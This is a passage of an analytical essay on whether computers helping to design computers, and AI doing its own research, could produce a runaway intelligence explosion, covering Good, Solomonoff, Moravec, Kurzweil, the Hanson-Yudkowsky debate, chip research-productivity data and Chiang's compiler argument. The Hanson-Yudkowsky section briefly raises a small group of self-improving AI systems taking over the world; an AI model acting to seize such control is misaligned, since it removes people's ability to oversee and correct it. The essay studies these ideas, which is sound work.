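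Intel's *High-Performance Computing For Silicon Design* reports that a new computing system cut the final preparation of a design for the factory from 25 days for its first 65 nm processor to 10 days for its first 45 nm one. The 15 days saved are about 2 per cent of a two-year cycle. Demand for the system later rose about 30-fold as Intel moved to 14 nm, so Intel needed much more computing just to preserve the gain.

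Intel's IT department claims larger savings for the whole period before the first silicon. It reported saving 13 weeks for 2023 (Intel, 2024) and 19 weeks for 2024. Nineteen weeks would be 12 per cent of a three-year project. Intel does not give a baseline for either figure, and both may include the effects of better software and methods as well as faster machines. Savings of this size are much closer to Yudkowsky's one month in 18 than to Harris's factor of hundreds, although none of these changes supplied ten years' worth of extra computing at once. A fairer test would give similar design teams very different amounts of computing and compare their finishing dates.

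## Why did some expect the loop to run away?

At Intel, faster computers and better tools have saved weeks or months on projects that take years. Writers who expected computing to run away were generally thinking of a later stage, when machines would do the designers' work rather than just help with it.

They often called the result a singularity, a word that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made popular. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula gives an infinite value. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of the term in discussions of technology. One is infinite progress, which he says few people, if any, consider plausible.

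### Machines that design machines

The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind and make the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

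Much of the argument depends on the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Such a machine would surpass people at every part of chip design, including choosing what to build, finding improvements and judging the results, whereas a placement program surpasses them at one part and leaves the rest to people.

An explosion also requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and each machine designs a better successor, but each gain is half the previous one. The scores are then 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, but none ever reaches 200. Each round of design must also be fairly quick. If each machine needed fifty years to design the next, Good's premises would still hold, but progress would be too slow to call an explosion.

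### When each doubling halves the next

Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, tried to calculate the pace. Ord retells his idea in its simplest form. AI systems do all the work of keeping Moore's law going, and they run on the chips that they develop. Each time the chips double in speed, these researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the total time in years is

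2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Each doubling takes half the time remaining before the end of year 4. Two years remain after the first doubling and one year after the second. After the tenth, about a day and a half remains, and infinitely many more doublings must happen in that time.

This result depends on three assumptions: every doubling takes the same amount of research, the time that research takes depends only on how fast the researchers work, and there is always another doubling to find.

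Solomonoff's own model was more gradual. He assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys was doubling about every four years, and that this rate was proportional to the size of the computer science community. Machines as capable as human computer scientists would count as members. Once the machines had as much capacity as the human members, the community would be twice as large, and the doubling time would fall from four years to two.

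Let c be the size of the community and x the computing that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733 × c

In the first equation, spending enlarges the community, and does so faster as machines get cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes machines cheaper sooner. The constant 0.1733 gives a four-year doubling time if the community stays at its original size.

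For any positive spending, c reaches infinity in a finite time. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, and Solomonoff calculated that c would reach infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Cutting spending by a factor of 100 therefore makes the wait for the singularity less than five times as long, because human scientists keep making computers cheaper in the meantime.

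Solomonoff wrote that in science an infinite result usually means that the equations stop being valid near that point, so he did not expect growth to become infinite. He considered the critical assumption to be that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had required a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and for those still undiscovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". But he thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

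### From knowledge to speed

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, derived both ordinary Moore's law and a runaway from the same relationship between knowledge and speed. Let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of computers. Moravec assumed that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor:

V = e^W

For example, one discovery might halve the number of calculations a task needs, and another might let the same number of gates do twice as many calculations per second. Together they would make the task four times as fast.

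If a constant number of people produce knowledge at a steady rate, without help from computers, then

dW/dt = 1, so W = t and V = e^t

Speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then

dW/dt = V = e^W, so V = −1/t

Here t rises from a negative number towards zero. The speed is ¼ at t = −4, ½ at −2 and 1 at −1, and it becomes infinite at zero.

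Moravec thought a mixture was the most realistic case, with people working steadily while computers contribute more and more:

dW/dt = 1 + V, so V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

The table compares this mixture with people working alone, if their work alone doubles computer speed every two years.

| Years before the singularity | Speed, people only | Speed, people and computers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 14.4 | 0.0067 | 0.0068 |
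| 5.8 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 2.9 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 1.4 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 9.5 |

More than fourteen years before the singularity, the two speeds differ by less than 1 per cent. Decades of steady exponential growth are therefore equally compatible with this model and with a plain exponential that never runs away.

Moravec considered V = e^W, in which computer speed V grows exponentially with knowledge W, "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so the gains do not all multiply, and searching through more knowledge may take more computing. A weaker assumption, that speed grew only as e^√W, still produced a singularity. If speed was proportional to knowledge, knowledge grew exponentially, without a singularity. But if knowledge increased both the speed of each computer and the number of computers, total computing power grew as W², which again produced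 a singularity.

He looked more closely at this border in Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He used the same kind of equation as Ord, with exponents above 1. For a quantity that starts at 1,

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), so x = (n/(n − t))^n

and the singularity comes at t = n. With an exponent of 2, n is 1 and the singularity is one time unit away. With an exponent of 1.01, it is 100 units away. In that time, even an ordinary exponential with the same starting rate would grow more than 10⁴³-fold. A real technology with an exponent just above 1 would probably meet some physical limit long before its curve differed much from an exponential.

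### A growth rate that grows

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued more broadly that progress speeds up in both biological evolution and technology because the methods that emerge at one stage help to create the next. One of his examples was computer-assisted design, which allows the rapid development of the next generation of computers.

Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. But he counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology to provide exponential growth in computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each technology follows an S-shaped curve, and he expected a new one to take over whenever the old one flattened.

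He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. By his reckoning, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The formula he fitted to the data implies a gentler acceleration, with a doubling time of about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. At that pace, the growth rate itself doubles about every 57 years.

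His model uses the same quantities as Moravec's, but with speed proportional to knowledge. Computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, so

dW/dt = k × W

where k is a constant. This gives an ordinary exponential. To obtain acceleration, Kurzweil added that spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially:

dW/dt = k × N × W

The percentage growth rate is now k × N, so it rises exactly as fast as spending does. The result is a double exponential, an exponential curve whose growth rate also grows exponentially. (The formula Kurzweil printed as the solution has t² in the exponent and grows more slowly than this, but his equations do give a double exponential.)

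In this model, computers that help to design computers produce only steady exponential growth, and the growth rate rises only while spending does. Kurzweil expected spending to rise because people devote more resources to a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Even with rising spending, the model has no singularity in the mathematical sense, and Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would remain finite, though extraordinarily large.

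The researcher Ilkka Tuomi challenged the data behind such forecasts. According to Arnold Kling's summary of his case, Moore's law has several versions, some about transistor counts and others about the cost of computing, but for each the data tend to show a doubling time longer than 18 months, perhaps closer to three years. Over 30 years, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by about a billion, doubling every 18 months by about a million, and doubling every three years by only about a thousand.

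Kurzweil's essay contains an answer to part of this. He argued that transistor counts are too narrow a measure because designers also find better ways to use the transistors, such as starting one instruction before the previous one has finished. He preferred to track speed per dollar across all five technologies. That would answer an objection to transistor counts alone, but according to Kling, Tuomi's criticism also covered the cost of computing. Doubling every three years would still be exponential growth, but Kurzweil gave the same doubling time for 1910 to 1950. So if Tuomi was right about recent decades, there was little sign of the acceleration Kurzweil claimed.

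### Engineers who run on their own chips

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compared two thought experiments. In the one about Intel, he guessed that much better computers would save little time. In the other, he imagined that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed.

With suitable units, Moore's law gives computer speed as s = e^t, where t is calendar time. But the passing of years does not improve chips; research does. Yudkowsky therefore supposed that speed really depends on y, the total time that researchers have experienced while working:

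s = e^y

Human brains run at a constant speed, so until now y and t have increased together, and the historical record fits both formulas equally well. The two separate once researchers run on computers. If a computer runs a researcher s times as fast as a human brain, that researcher experiences s years in each calendar year:

dy/dt = s = e^y

Moving y to one side and adding up both sides gives

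e^(−y) = C − t, so y = −ln(C − t)

where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. As t approaches C, the expression in brackets approaches zero and y goes to infinity. This is Moravec's equation for computers that produce all the knowledge, with research time in place of knowledge. The doubling times are 18 months, then 9, then 4½, and they add up to three years.

Yudkowsky then applied the windfall test by giving the researchers chips from six doublings ahead. They would run 64 times as fast, so a doubling that used to take 18 months would take less than nine days. A faster computer shortens the time human engineers spend waiting for it, but engineers who run on the computer would also read, argue and make decisions faster.

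Even a long stagnation would seem short to people outside. If the researchers ran at 64 times human speed and needed ten years of their own time to find the next improvement, only about two months would pass on the calendar. But if they never found another improvement, they would stay at that speed.

Besides faster thinking, Yudkowsky had to assume that the researchers' robots and sensors sped up too, and that investors and customers ran on the same chips. He said that if the physical equipment improved more slowly and held up the work, the equation should use its rate of progress instead of the chips'. He said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic" and used it only to illustrate a strong loop. It deals with faster minds, whereas he thought smarter minds were the important and difficult part of an intelligence explosion.

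### Mutual help without acceleration

A small example illustrates Hanson's objection that a loop of mutual help need not accelerate. A 10 per cent better compiler might help engineers design a 5 per cent better chip, which might help programmers make the compiler another 2.5 per cent better, with each gain half the size of the last. The loop would never stop, but the gains together would come to only about 21 per cent. If each gain were as large as the one before, improvement would be exponential, at 10 per cent a step. For growth to accelerate, the percentage gains would have to increase, or the steps would have to get shorter.

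Hanson also found Yudkowsky's model extremely stark because it left out the usual elements of even the simplest economic growth models. Yudkowsky replied that by "recursion" he meant taking a process that improves with time, y = F(t), and making its speed depend on its own output, dy/dt = F(y), which is more specific than a loop of mutual help. He added that such a process can still stay stuck indefinitely, as self-optimising compilers do, if its output is flat or bounded.

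Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued over a real case in their 2008 debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company with a set of tools for improving tools. It keeps its best inventions to itself and uses them to make better ones, until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

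In Hanson's view, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 he proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools for intellectual work. He then led a skilled team that built such tools and used them to develop better ones. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, linked documents and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Although the team had many of the right ideas years before anyone else, its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

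Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool depends not only on a few important insights but also on thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart's team much. He asked why anyone should expect a small group of AI systems to improve themselves rapidly and take over the world if the same story about UberTool was implausible.

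Yudkowsky thought the loop was too weak. Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips," he wrote, and Engelbart's inventions did not speed up his engineering enough to produce the next ones much sooner. In the bond analogy, his few bonds paid too little interest to buy many more.

Engelbart's experience fits both explanations. His team would have improved slowly if its loop was weak or if it lacked thousands of small insights, and the lack of insights may have been why the loop was weak. The team also lost its funding, which cut the experiment short. The experiment is good evidence that talented people with better tools do not automatically pull far ahead of everyone else, but it is weaker evidence about machines that could supply the small insights themselves, since Engelbart had no such machines.

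### When rounds take time

Solomonoff, Moravec and Yudkowsky all wrote equations in which every small improvement immediately speeds up the next. Real loops run in separate rounds, which makes a singularity much harder to reach.

Ord proves that a singularity requires two conditions. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit before some date, and the improvements must add up to an unlimited total.

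It is not enough for the rounds to get shorter and shorter. In both of the following series, the first round takes one year and the length of a round shrinks towards zero:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no finite total

The second series grows without limit because its terms form groups that each add at least ½. The third and fourth terms together exceed ½, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on.

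| Rounds completed | Years passed, first series | Years passed, second series |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 2.08 |
| 10 | just under 2 | 2.93 |
| 100 | just under 2 | 5.19 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 2 | 14.39 |

With the first series, even a fixed improvement per round produces a singularity. A technology that gains one point each round will pass every possible score before the end of year 2.

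With the second series, a technology's level never reaches infinity, however much each round improves it, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Suppose that the technology starts at level 1 and that each round multiplies its level A by 2^A. The level goes from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years from the start, it has 620 digits.

Solomonoff's idea meets both conditions because each doubling takes half as long as the last. Moravec found that a slower speedup can also produce a singularity. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the rounds follow the second series and there is no singularity. If it is n² times as fast, there is a singularity, because the rounds take 1 year, ¼ year, ⅑ year and so on, which adds up to about 1.64 years.

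Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He notes that some loops that could improve AI take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. Rewriting the software around an AI model can take seconds, but he expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly.

With a minimum generation time of three months, the doublings in Solomonoff's series would take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, and then 3 months each. Computers would be 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed would then grow 16-fold every year. Ord considers a similar path plausible for AI, with exponential growth at a human pace, then acceleration as the rounds shorten, then faster exponential growth at a machine pace, and finally a plateau.

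Measurements of growth would not show whether a singularity was coming. If a technology grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, it would be growing faster than any exponential. But if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the technology would never reach infinity in finite time.

Change can be rapid without a singularity, or even a change in the shape of the growth curve. Ord points out that if AI made its own development ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

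## Why was growth steady rather than accelerating?

Engineers have used computers to help design computers since the 1950s. Those computers have become far faster, but the number of transistors on leading chips has kept growing at about the same percentage rate. It doubled every 2.1 years between Intel's 4004 (1971) and the Pentium (1993). Between the Pentium and Nvidia's Rubin (2026), it doubled every 2.0 years, or every 2.1 years if only one of Rubin's two pieces of silicon is counted.

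### An uneven record

Speed and cost have changed less regularly than transistor counts. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared the speed and cost of standard calculations on 253 devices, from early calculators to personal computers. He estimated that performance had improved on calculation by hand by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. Before about 1944, gains averaged around 3 per cent a year, probably close to the rate for the whole economy. The table converts his estimates for later periods into ordinary yearly falls in cost.

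| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of a calculation | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 14 months |

Progress slowed for forty years, sped up sharply and then slowed a little. Nordhaus could not explain the slow stretch in the 1960s and 1970s. His measure of performance also changes from addition times to modern test programs, which could distort the trend. But a direct test of addition and multiplication on one personal computer found it was 470 billion times as fast as hand calculation, reasonably close to the 410 billion in his index.

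Over a long enough period, growth does accelerate. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports that all the relevant performance measures appear to improve faster than exponentially, and it examines explanations with and without a singularity. This is evidence against a single steady exponential, but not necessarily for a strong feedback loop. In Nordhaus's data, the largest change came in the 1940s, before engineers used computers to design other computers. The speed-up after 1985 is a better candidate for such feedback because it followed the first programs that could place and wire much of a processor, but it did not lead to further acceleration.

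### The end of rising clock speeds

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling after the first author of a 1974 paper. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a post on the Shape of Code blog, explains that shrinking a transistor's dimensions and operating voltage by 30 per cent roughly halves its area and its power use at the same clock speed. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same space without producing more heat.

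This stopped working in the 2000s. Engineers struggled to lower the voltage below about one volt, and an insulating layer in the transistor leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. The blog dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2007, while *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) dates the end of the trend in single-processor speed to 2004.

The industry had to lower its roadmap's projections for clock frequency. Kahng's *Lithography-Induced Limits to Scaling of Design Quality* reports that projected growth fell from 41 per cent a year to 17 and then to 8. At 41 per cent, a tenfold increase takes less than seven years, but at 8 per cent it takes about 30.

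Transistor density held up better. Factories could still print patterns fine enough to double density with each manufacturing generation, but from about 2007 the density of actual products rose only 1.6-fold per generation, or about 4-fold over three generations instead of 8-fold. Transistor counts can stay on trend when density falls behind, because a chip can use more silicon, as Rubin does with its two pieces.

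The cost of computation has also kept falling rapidly. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) took cloud computing and new types of chip into account and found that the decline did not slow until the mid-2010s.

### When computers do only part of the work

Suppose engineers spend 30 per cent of a design cycle waiting for their computers, and people's own work fills the other 70 per cent. (The 30 per cent is an assumption for the sake of the example.) If computers become s times as fast, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

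1 / (0.7 + 0.3/s)

This is 1.18 for computers twice as fast, 1.37 for computers ten times as fast, and 1.43 for infinitely fast ones.

A 24-month design cycle has 7.2 months of computing and 16.8 months of human work. If each cycle produces chips that are twice as fast and the next design needs the same amount of computing, the cycles last 24 months, then 20.4, 18.6 and 17.7, approaching 16.8. If transistor counts double in each cycle, their growth rises from 41 per cent a year towards 64 per cent and levels off, because faster chips shorten only the computing.

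Actual chip design did not accelerate even that much, because companies used faster computers to design larger chips. They also hired many more people to design them.

### Eighteen times the research for the same growth

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. They added up the relevant research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the average income of men with a university degree. This gives roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired, which rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The version they published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020 gives much the same figure, "more than 18 times".

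"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" takes transistor counts to have grown at a constant 35 per cent a year over the same period. This rate is continuously compounded, equivalent to 41 per cent a year in ordinary terms, or a doubling every two years. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Since growth stayed the same while research rose 18-fold, productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year. Productivity halved about every ten years, so the industry had to double its research that often to maintain the same growth.

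If each researcher had stayed as productive as in 1971, growth would have been 18 times as fast by 2014, with transistor counts doubling about every 40 days.

The size of the increase depends on which research is counted, and other ways of adding up the industry's spending give increases between 8-fold and 26-fold. Intel's research rose 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the total in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects its growth into a large company. The industry-wide increase would be too high if the data missed more research in the early years than later. To reduce this risk, Bloom and colleagues included firms that are no longer household names. They also assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant rate. If growth slowed towards the end, research productivity fell further than they calculated.

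Researchers in 2014 had far better computers than researchers in 1971. The calculation includes what companies spent on those machines but not how much more computing each dollar bought, so any help from better computers should appear as higher research productivity. Productivity fell anyway, though better computers may have slowed the decline.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether the decline in research productivity should surprise anyone. By its figures, chip density has grown 32-million-fold since 1970, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did. That doubling takes about 25 times as many researchers, so each one adds over a million times as much density. By this measure, research has become far more productive.

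Both descriptions are correct. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that improves chips by a constant percentage, and they acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. The percentage measure is the relevant one for explaining why growth did not accelerate, because acceleration means a rising percentage rate.

### Factories, money and physical time

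New chips also need new factories. According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, or 32-fold in 20 years. Transistor counts grow about 1,000-fold in that time, so each transistor can still become cheaper to make, but a company has to risk more money on every new generation.

The need to recover the cost of a factory discourages companies from speeding up. Suppose a factory costs $10 billion and has to pay for itself before the next generation makes its chips less valuable. If that takes two years, the factory must earn $5 billion a year above its running costs. If better design tools shorten that to one year, it must earn $10 billion a year, but customers do not necessarily spend twice as much. Some factories go on making older chips profitably, but this only partly solves the problem.

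An earlier post on the same blog reproduces estimates of what a factory charges to process a wafer, the silicon disc on which it makes many chips at once. The price rose from $1,650 at the 90 nm node in 2004 to $16,988 at the 5 nm node in 2020. Newer nodes fitted so many more transistors on a wafer that the price of an equivalent chip still fell from $2,433 to $238. But that chip had already cost $233 at 7 nm, so moving to 5 nm saved customers nothing per chip and was worthwhile only for lower power use or higher speed.

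Physical trials also take time, and the factory's machines may take decades to develop. Such long projects weaken the feedback. Transistor counts double about ten times in 20 years, so the first experiments in a 20-year project rely on chips with about a thousandth as many transistors as the chips the project eventually helps to make.

A minimum time per generation also helps explain why growth was steady. If each generation takes the same time and improves chips by the same percentage, growth is exponential. But physical limits alone do not explain why the interval was two years for so long, or why each step was a doubling.

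### A timetable for the whole industry

Growth was steady partly because companies planned it that way. According to Kahng, engineers reduced the spacing of the finest wires by 30 per cent each generation. Since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, the same circuit needed about half the area.

A new generation of chips depends on printing machines, materials and test equipment from many companies, which must all be ready at about the same time. The industry roadmap, ITRS, coordinated them. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, by Chan, Kahng and colleagues, explains that the roadmap used models of typical processors to determine what transistors, printing, wiring and testing would have to achieve. A supplier that was late could lose customers, but one that was two years early might have to wait for everyone else. Suppliers therefore had more reason to meet the schedule than to beat it.

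Chip makers had their own financial reasons to keep up. The first company to halve the size of its transistors could make twice as many processors from a wafer and charge more for them because they were faster. New software often needed more memory or a newer processor, so customers replaced their computers regularly, and those sales helped pay for the next factory. As each new factory required a larger investment, one processor company after another decided not to build one.

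Yudkowsky suggested that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to match the pace people expected, even if the underlying problems became harder at an irregular rate. He did not know how to check this from public data. If he is right, growth was steady partly because managers chose to maintain that pace, and doing so required the 18-fold rise in research.

The roadmap cannot be the whole explanation. Transistor counts doubled at about the same pace between 1971 and 1993, before the international roadmap existed, although Moore's forecast already gave companies a target. Coordination could also only keep improvements on schedule if they were technically possible. The 2011 ITRS projected that half the spacing of the finest wires would reach 27 nm by 2013, but the 2013 edition revised the figure to 40 nm.

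### An equation for steady growth

A standard equation from the economics of growth, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies to AI, combines the amount of research with its increasing difficulty:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of chip technology, L is research labour, and δ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if it is below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate or obstruct one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as technology advances.

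Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

For this to stay constant, L^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate. L^λ grows λ times as fast as L, and A^β grows β times as fast as A, so

λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A

growth rate of L = (β/λ) × growth rate of A

Bloom and colleagues found that transistor counts grew 35 per cent a year and research about 7 per cent. So β/λ is 7/35, or 0.2, and λ/β is about 5. The totals over 43 years agree. Transistor counts grew about 3 million-fold, and 3 million to the power 0.2 is about 20, close to the measured 18-fold rise in research.

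These data determine only the ratio λ/β, which is about 5. For example, λ could be 1 and β 0.2, or λ could be 0.75 and β about 0.15. With the other industry-wide measures of research, the ratio is between 4.6 and 7.3.

With λ at 1 and constant research labour, the equation reduces to the simple one for feedback loops, dA/dt = k × A^r, with r at 0.8. This exponent already includes the help researchers got from better chips, because L does not count the rising power of their computers. On this estimate, the loop was real but too weak to sustain exponential growth on its own, which would require an r of 1. But the estimate comes from a single trend, so it cannot separate the effect of better chips from other changes over those 43 years.

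The equation also shows how growth can be steady without careful management. If research labour grows at a constant 7 per cent, a temporary burst of progress means that further improvements become harder to find earlier than they otherwise would, so growth slows again. A shortfall has the opposite effect. With these numbers, about half of a small deviation disappears in ten years.

### The same equation without human researchers

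The calculation so far treats research labour as people, whose number does not rise automatically when chips improve. Suppose instead that the researchers run on the chips, as AI systems would, and that L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with a constant multiple of A gives

dA/dt = k × A^λ × A^(1−β) = k × A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, the exponent is 1.8.

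The table compares three cases. In each, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 35 per cent a year.

| Years | L stays constant | L grows 7% a year | L rises in proportion to A |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| 3 | 2.59 | 2.86 | 9.88 |
| 3.5 | 2.99 | 3.40 | 133 |
| 10 | 14 | 33 | – |

In the last column, the formula reaches infinity after about 3.6 years, despite the evidence that chip research gets harder. Each doubling of chip technology doubles the labour available but makes the next percentage gain only about 15 per cent harder, since 2^0.2 is about 1.15. Even large errors in the measured ratio of 5 would leave it above 1, the level above which growth becomes hyperbolic.

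Chips are an unusually favourable case. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for chips but 3.4 for the productivity of the whole American economy, again with λ at 1. Each doubling of the economy's productivity would make the same percentage gain more than ten times as hard to achieve, so growth would slow even if L rose in proportion to A. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because research effort grew quickly, not because the problems became harder especially fast.

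Steady growth in the past is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if chips supplied the research labour. But the equation leaves out several things that would matter in that case, including capital. Even with many more researchers, companies would still need factories for them to experiment in and money to build the next ones. A fuller model would include the rising cost of those factories and customers' willingness to pay for them.

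The equation also leaves out generation time, which, by Ord's theorem, would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for a singularity to occur.

Finally, β is an average over 43 years in which engineers kept finding ways to make transistors smaller, and it may not stay at 0.2. Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his graph showed computing power growing at the same pace even after an ordinary computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil suggested, off the cuff, that Moore's law might become harder to sustain as fast as the machines became better at solving problems. Yudkowsky thought this would be an unlikely coincidence. He expected faster engineers to speed up Moore's law, at least until they reached a physical limit.

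Such a limit can take effect suddenly. In the 2000s, clock speeds stopped rising within a few years, even though the industry's research effort was still growing.

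## Is a self-compiling compiler a good model of AI improving itself?

A compiler that repeatedly compiles its own unchanged source code stops improving after the second round. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 New Yorker essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that an AI program that tried to improve itself would stop in the same way.

His comparison fits AI work that produces the same answers more efficiently, but it fits badly when an AI system changes its own behaviour. Such a system can still run out of improvements, though for other reasons.

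### Chiang's argument

Chiang imagines a programmer who uses a slow compiler to translate the source code of a better one, then has the new compiler compile itself. As in GCC's build, the result runs faster, but further rounds don't improve it, because the compiler still contains only the optimisations that the programmer wrote.

Chiang also sees no reason to assume that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone else's from 300 to 350. He compares running an AI program as capable as an average programmer for a year on a computer 100 times as fast to locking an average person in a room for a century with one programming task. He accepts that human civilisation as a whole improves itself, but not that individuals do.

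### Replies to Chiang

Yudkowsky's *Recursion Magic* (2008) predates the essay but contains the best answer to the compiler argument. Yudkowsky used the same example and agreed that a compiler doesn't keep improving by compiling itself. He attributed this to the compiler's job, which is to make a program faster without changing what it does, so a compiler that improved its own logic would be breaking its rules.

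Yudkowsky also found an exception. Some optimisers could search for improvements for longer than anyone wants to wait, so they stop at a time limit. A faster version of such an optimiser gets further before the limit, and its output is better. If speed is measured relative to the original compiler, then

next speed = 1 + k × current speed

where k is the gain that the original compiler finds in the time allowed. With k at 0.2, the speed goes from 1 to 1.2, 1.24 and 1.248, and never passes 1.25. In general the limit is 1/(1 − k), so it would be 2 if k were 0.5 and 10 if k were 0.9. If k were 1 or more, there would be no limit. Yudkowsky called the formula unrealistic because it assumes that extra searching always pays equally well. Usually the easiest savings come first, which would make the total smaller.

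*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives similar illustrative figures, with gains of perhaps 20 per cent from the first application, 3 per cent from the second and nothing after a few more. These figures suit an optimiser with a time limit rather than an ordinary compiler, which gains nothing more after compiling itself once.

Yampolskiy also retells the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that if every AI system can build a slightly more capable one, a long enough series of systems leads to superintelligence. The argument assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. The equivalent assumption fails for self-compilation, because a compiler that runs 25 per cent faster is no better at inventing optimisations. Chalmers's assumption might hold for an AI system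 that became better at research, but we cannot tell from the compiler example whether it would.

A blog post, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, replies to the essay point by point, though its author claims no special expertise. It suggests that a jump from an IQ of 300 to 350 sounds implausible only because it is so large. A teacher with an IQ of 300 might produce a student with an IQ of 301, and fifty such steps would cover the distance. But fifty steps are enough only if they do not shrink. If each were 10 per cent smaller than the one before, the students' IQs would never reach 310.

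The post's better point is that training an AI model with 100 times as much computing power can make it more capable, even if nobody understands the resulting network. A compiler running on a computer 100 times as fast just produces exactly the same file sooner. However, someone has to supply the computers, and Yampolskiy does not count buying more hardware as recursive improvement, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself.

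*Until Its Time Comes* accepts most of Chiang's reasoning but rejects the assumption that computers would improve themselves without human help. People and AI systems improve AI together, so Chiang's own account of how a civilisation improves itself applies to AI.

### How to tell whether the comparison fits

An AI system that improves itself may differ from a self-compiling compiler in any of three ways. A compiler's output must do the same thing as its input, the compiler applies only the ideas in its source code, and programmers can check self-compilation exactly by comparing two files.

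The table compares four cases, including the coding agent in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026), which wrote a new version of itself from a description, and the self-modifying agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

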